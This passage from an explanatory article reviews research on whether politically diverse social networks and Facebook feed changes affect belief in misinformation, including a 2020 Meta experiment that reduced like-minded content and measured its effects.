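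He then showed 550 adults imitation Facebook posts with true and false political headlines. Those with more diverse networks rated both kinds as more accurate and were more willing to share them. They seem to have had a lower threshold for accepting headlines in general, without being better at telling true from false. In a further experiment with more than 2,000 people, some headlines had fact-checking labels and some participants were warned about false information. The labels and warnings influenced people's judgements, and worked equally well whether or not their networks were diverse. Platzman told Dolan that belief was more strongly associated with network diversity than with the labels.

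Platzman did not assign anyone a set of friends, so the causation could easily run the other way. Someone who trusts people in general may keep friends of both parties and also believe what they read. The measure of diversity relies on people's own descriptions of their networks, and a trusting person may be less likely to notice that their friends are one-sided. Trust and diversity change together over time, which rules out explanations based on fixed traits, but a change in mood or circumstances could still affect both.

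We can also infer little about partisan bias from higher trust in all news. If people with diverse friends are more willing to accept true stories that favour the other party, their thresholds for believing stories that favour each party may be closer together. That would be an improvement even if they also believed a few more falsehoods. But if they have lowered both thresholds equally, their bias is the same as everyone else's.

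Platzman's result is compatible with the network experiment, because he showed everyone the same headlines, while the groups in the network experiment differed mainly in which messages reached them. A diverse network could expose people to fewer implausible stories and still leave them more inclined to believe the ones they see. Given the experiment's exposure figures, people in mixed networks would have to accept about 73% of the congenial falsehoods they received, instead of 36%, to share as many as people in segregated networks. But real networks differ less from one another than the experimental ones did, so a much smaller increase in trust could be enough to offset the lower exposure.

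### Changing what people see on Facebook

The best test of these ideas on a real platform took place around the 2020 American election. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, worked with researchers at Facebook's owner, Meta, which had agreed it could not block publication of the results. They first measured what American adults saw in their feeds. For the median user, 50.4% of posts came from friends, pages and groups with similar politics and 14.7% from sources with opposing politics. Only about a fifth of users got more than three-quarters of their posts from like-minded sources.

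The researchers then ran an experiment with 23,377 consenting users. For a random half, Facebook moved all posts from like-minded sources down the feed from late September to late December. It included nonpolitical posts, such as family photographs, because they can still remind people which side they are on.

| Average share of posts seen | Normal feed | Changed feed |
|---|---|---|
| From like-minded sources | 53.7% | 36.2% |
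| From sources on the other side | 20.7% | 27.9% |
| From sources that leaned neither way | 25.6% | 35.9% |
| From sources that repeatedly posted misinformation | 0.76% | 0.55% |

(The last row overlaps with the others.) Posts from repeat sources of misinformation fell by more than a quarter as a proportion of the feed. Work on segregated networks would predict a change in this direction, but there were few such posts to begin with. People with a normal feed saw about two a day, compared with about 1.4 for people with a changed feed. Not all posts from these sources were false.

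The changed feed had no measurable effect on any of the eight attitudes the researchers had chosen in advance, which included dislike of the other party, ideological extremity and positions on political issues. One of the eight was the study's main measure of belief in false claims, and it covered party-friendly beliefs about misconduct in the election and its outcome. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on all eight. They also found no effects in particular groups, such as people with extreme views or few digital skills, across 272 comparisons.

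The limit of 0.12 standard deviations is small but not negligible. A persuasive article usually changes opinion by about five percentage points, which is 0.10 standard deviations on a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly. The experiment therefore rules out effects much larger than that. It can't rule out a smaller effect that might build up over years, although people who had recently joined Facebook responded no differently from long-time users.

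The lack of effect is less surprising given how little political content people saw. For the median user, only about 7% of posts were about politics and about 7% were news, and some posts may have been both. Participants could still watch television, talk to friends and read other websites. Beliefs about fraud in the 2020 election were also unusually hard to change, since politicians and news channels were repeating the claims every day. People with the changed feed were more likely than people with a normal feed to react to the like-minded posts they did see, which may have partly made up for seeing fewer of them.

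Nyhan and his co-authors decided for ethical reasons to reduce like-minded content rather than increase it. They point out that moving people further into an echo chamber could do more harm than moving them partly out of one does good. The experimental networks support this caution. In the segregated networks, 88% of a person's neighbours shared their politics, against 50% in the mixed ones. The Facebook users started at 54% and went down, so few of them moved through the range where segregation made such a difference to the spread of implausible stories.

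The Facebook experiment also changed individual feeds rather than the whole network. Fewer than 12,000 of 231 million American users had a changed feed, and their friends went on seeing and sharing what they always had. In the experiment by Stein and colleagues, mixing worked because people who refused to pass on implausible stories stopped them from reaching others. Changing one person's feed can reduce what that person sees, but it can't stop a story that has already spread through other people's feeds. To test whether mixing limits the spread of stories on a platform, researchers would have to change the feeds of whole communities and compare them with other communities, and no platform has yet published such a test.
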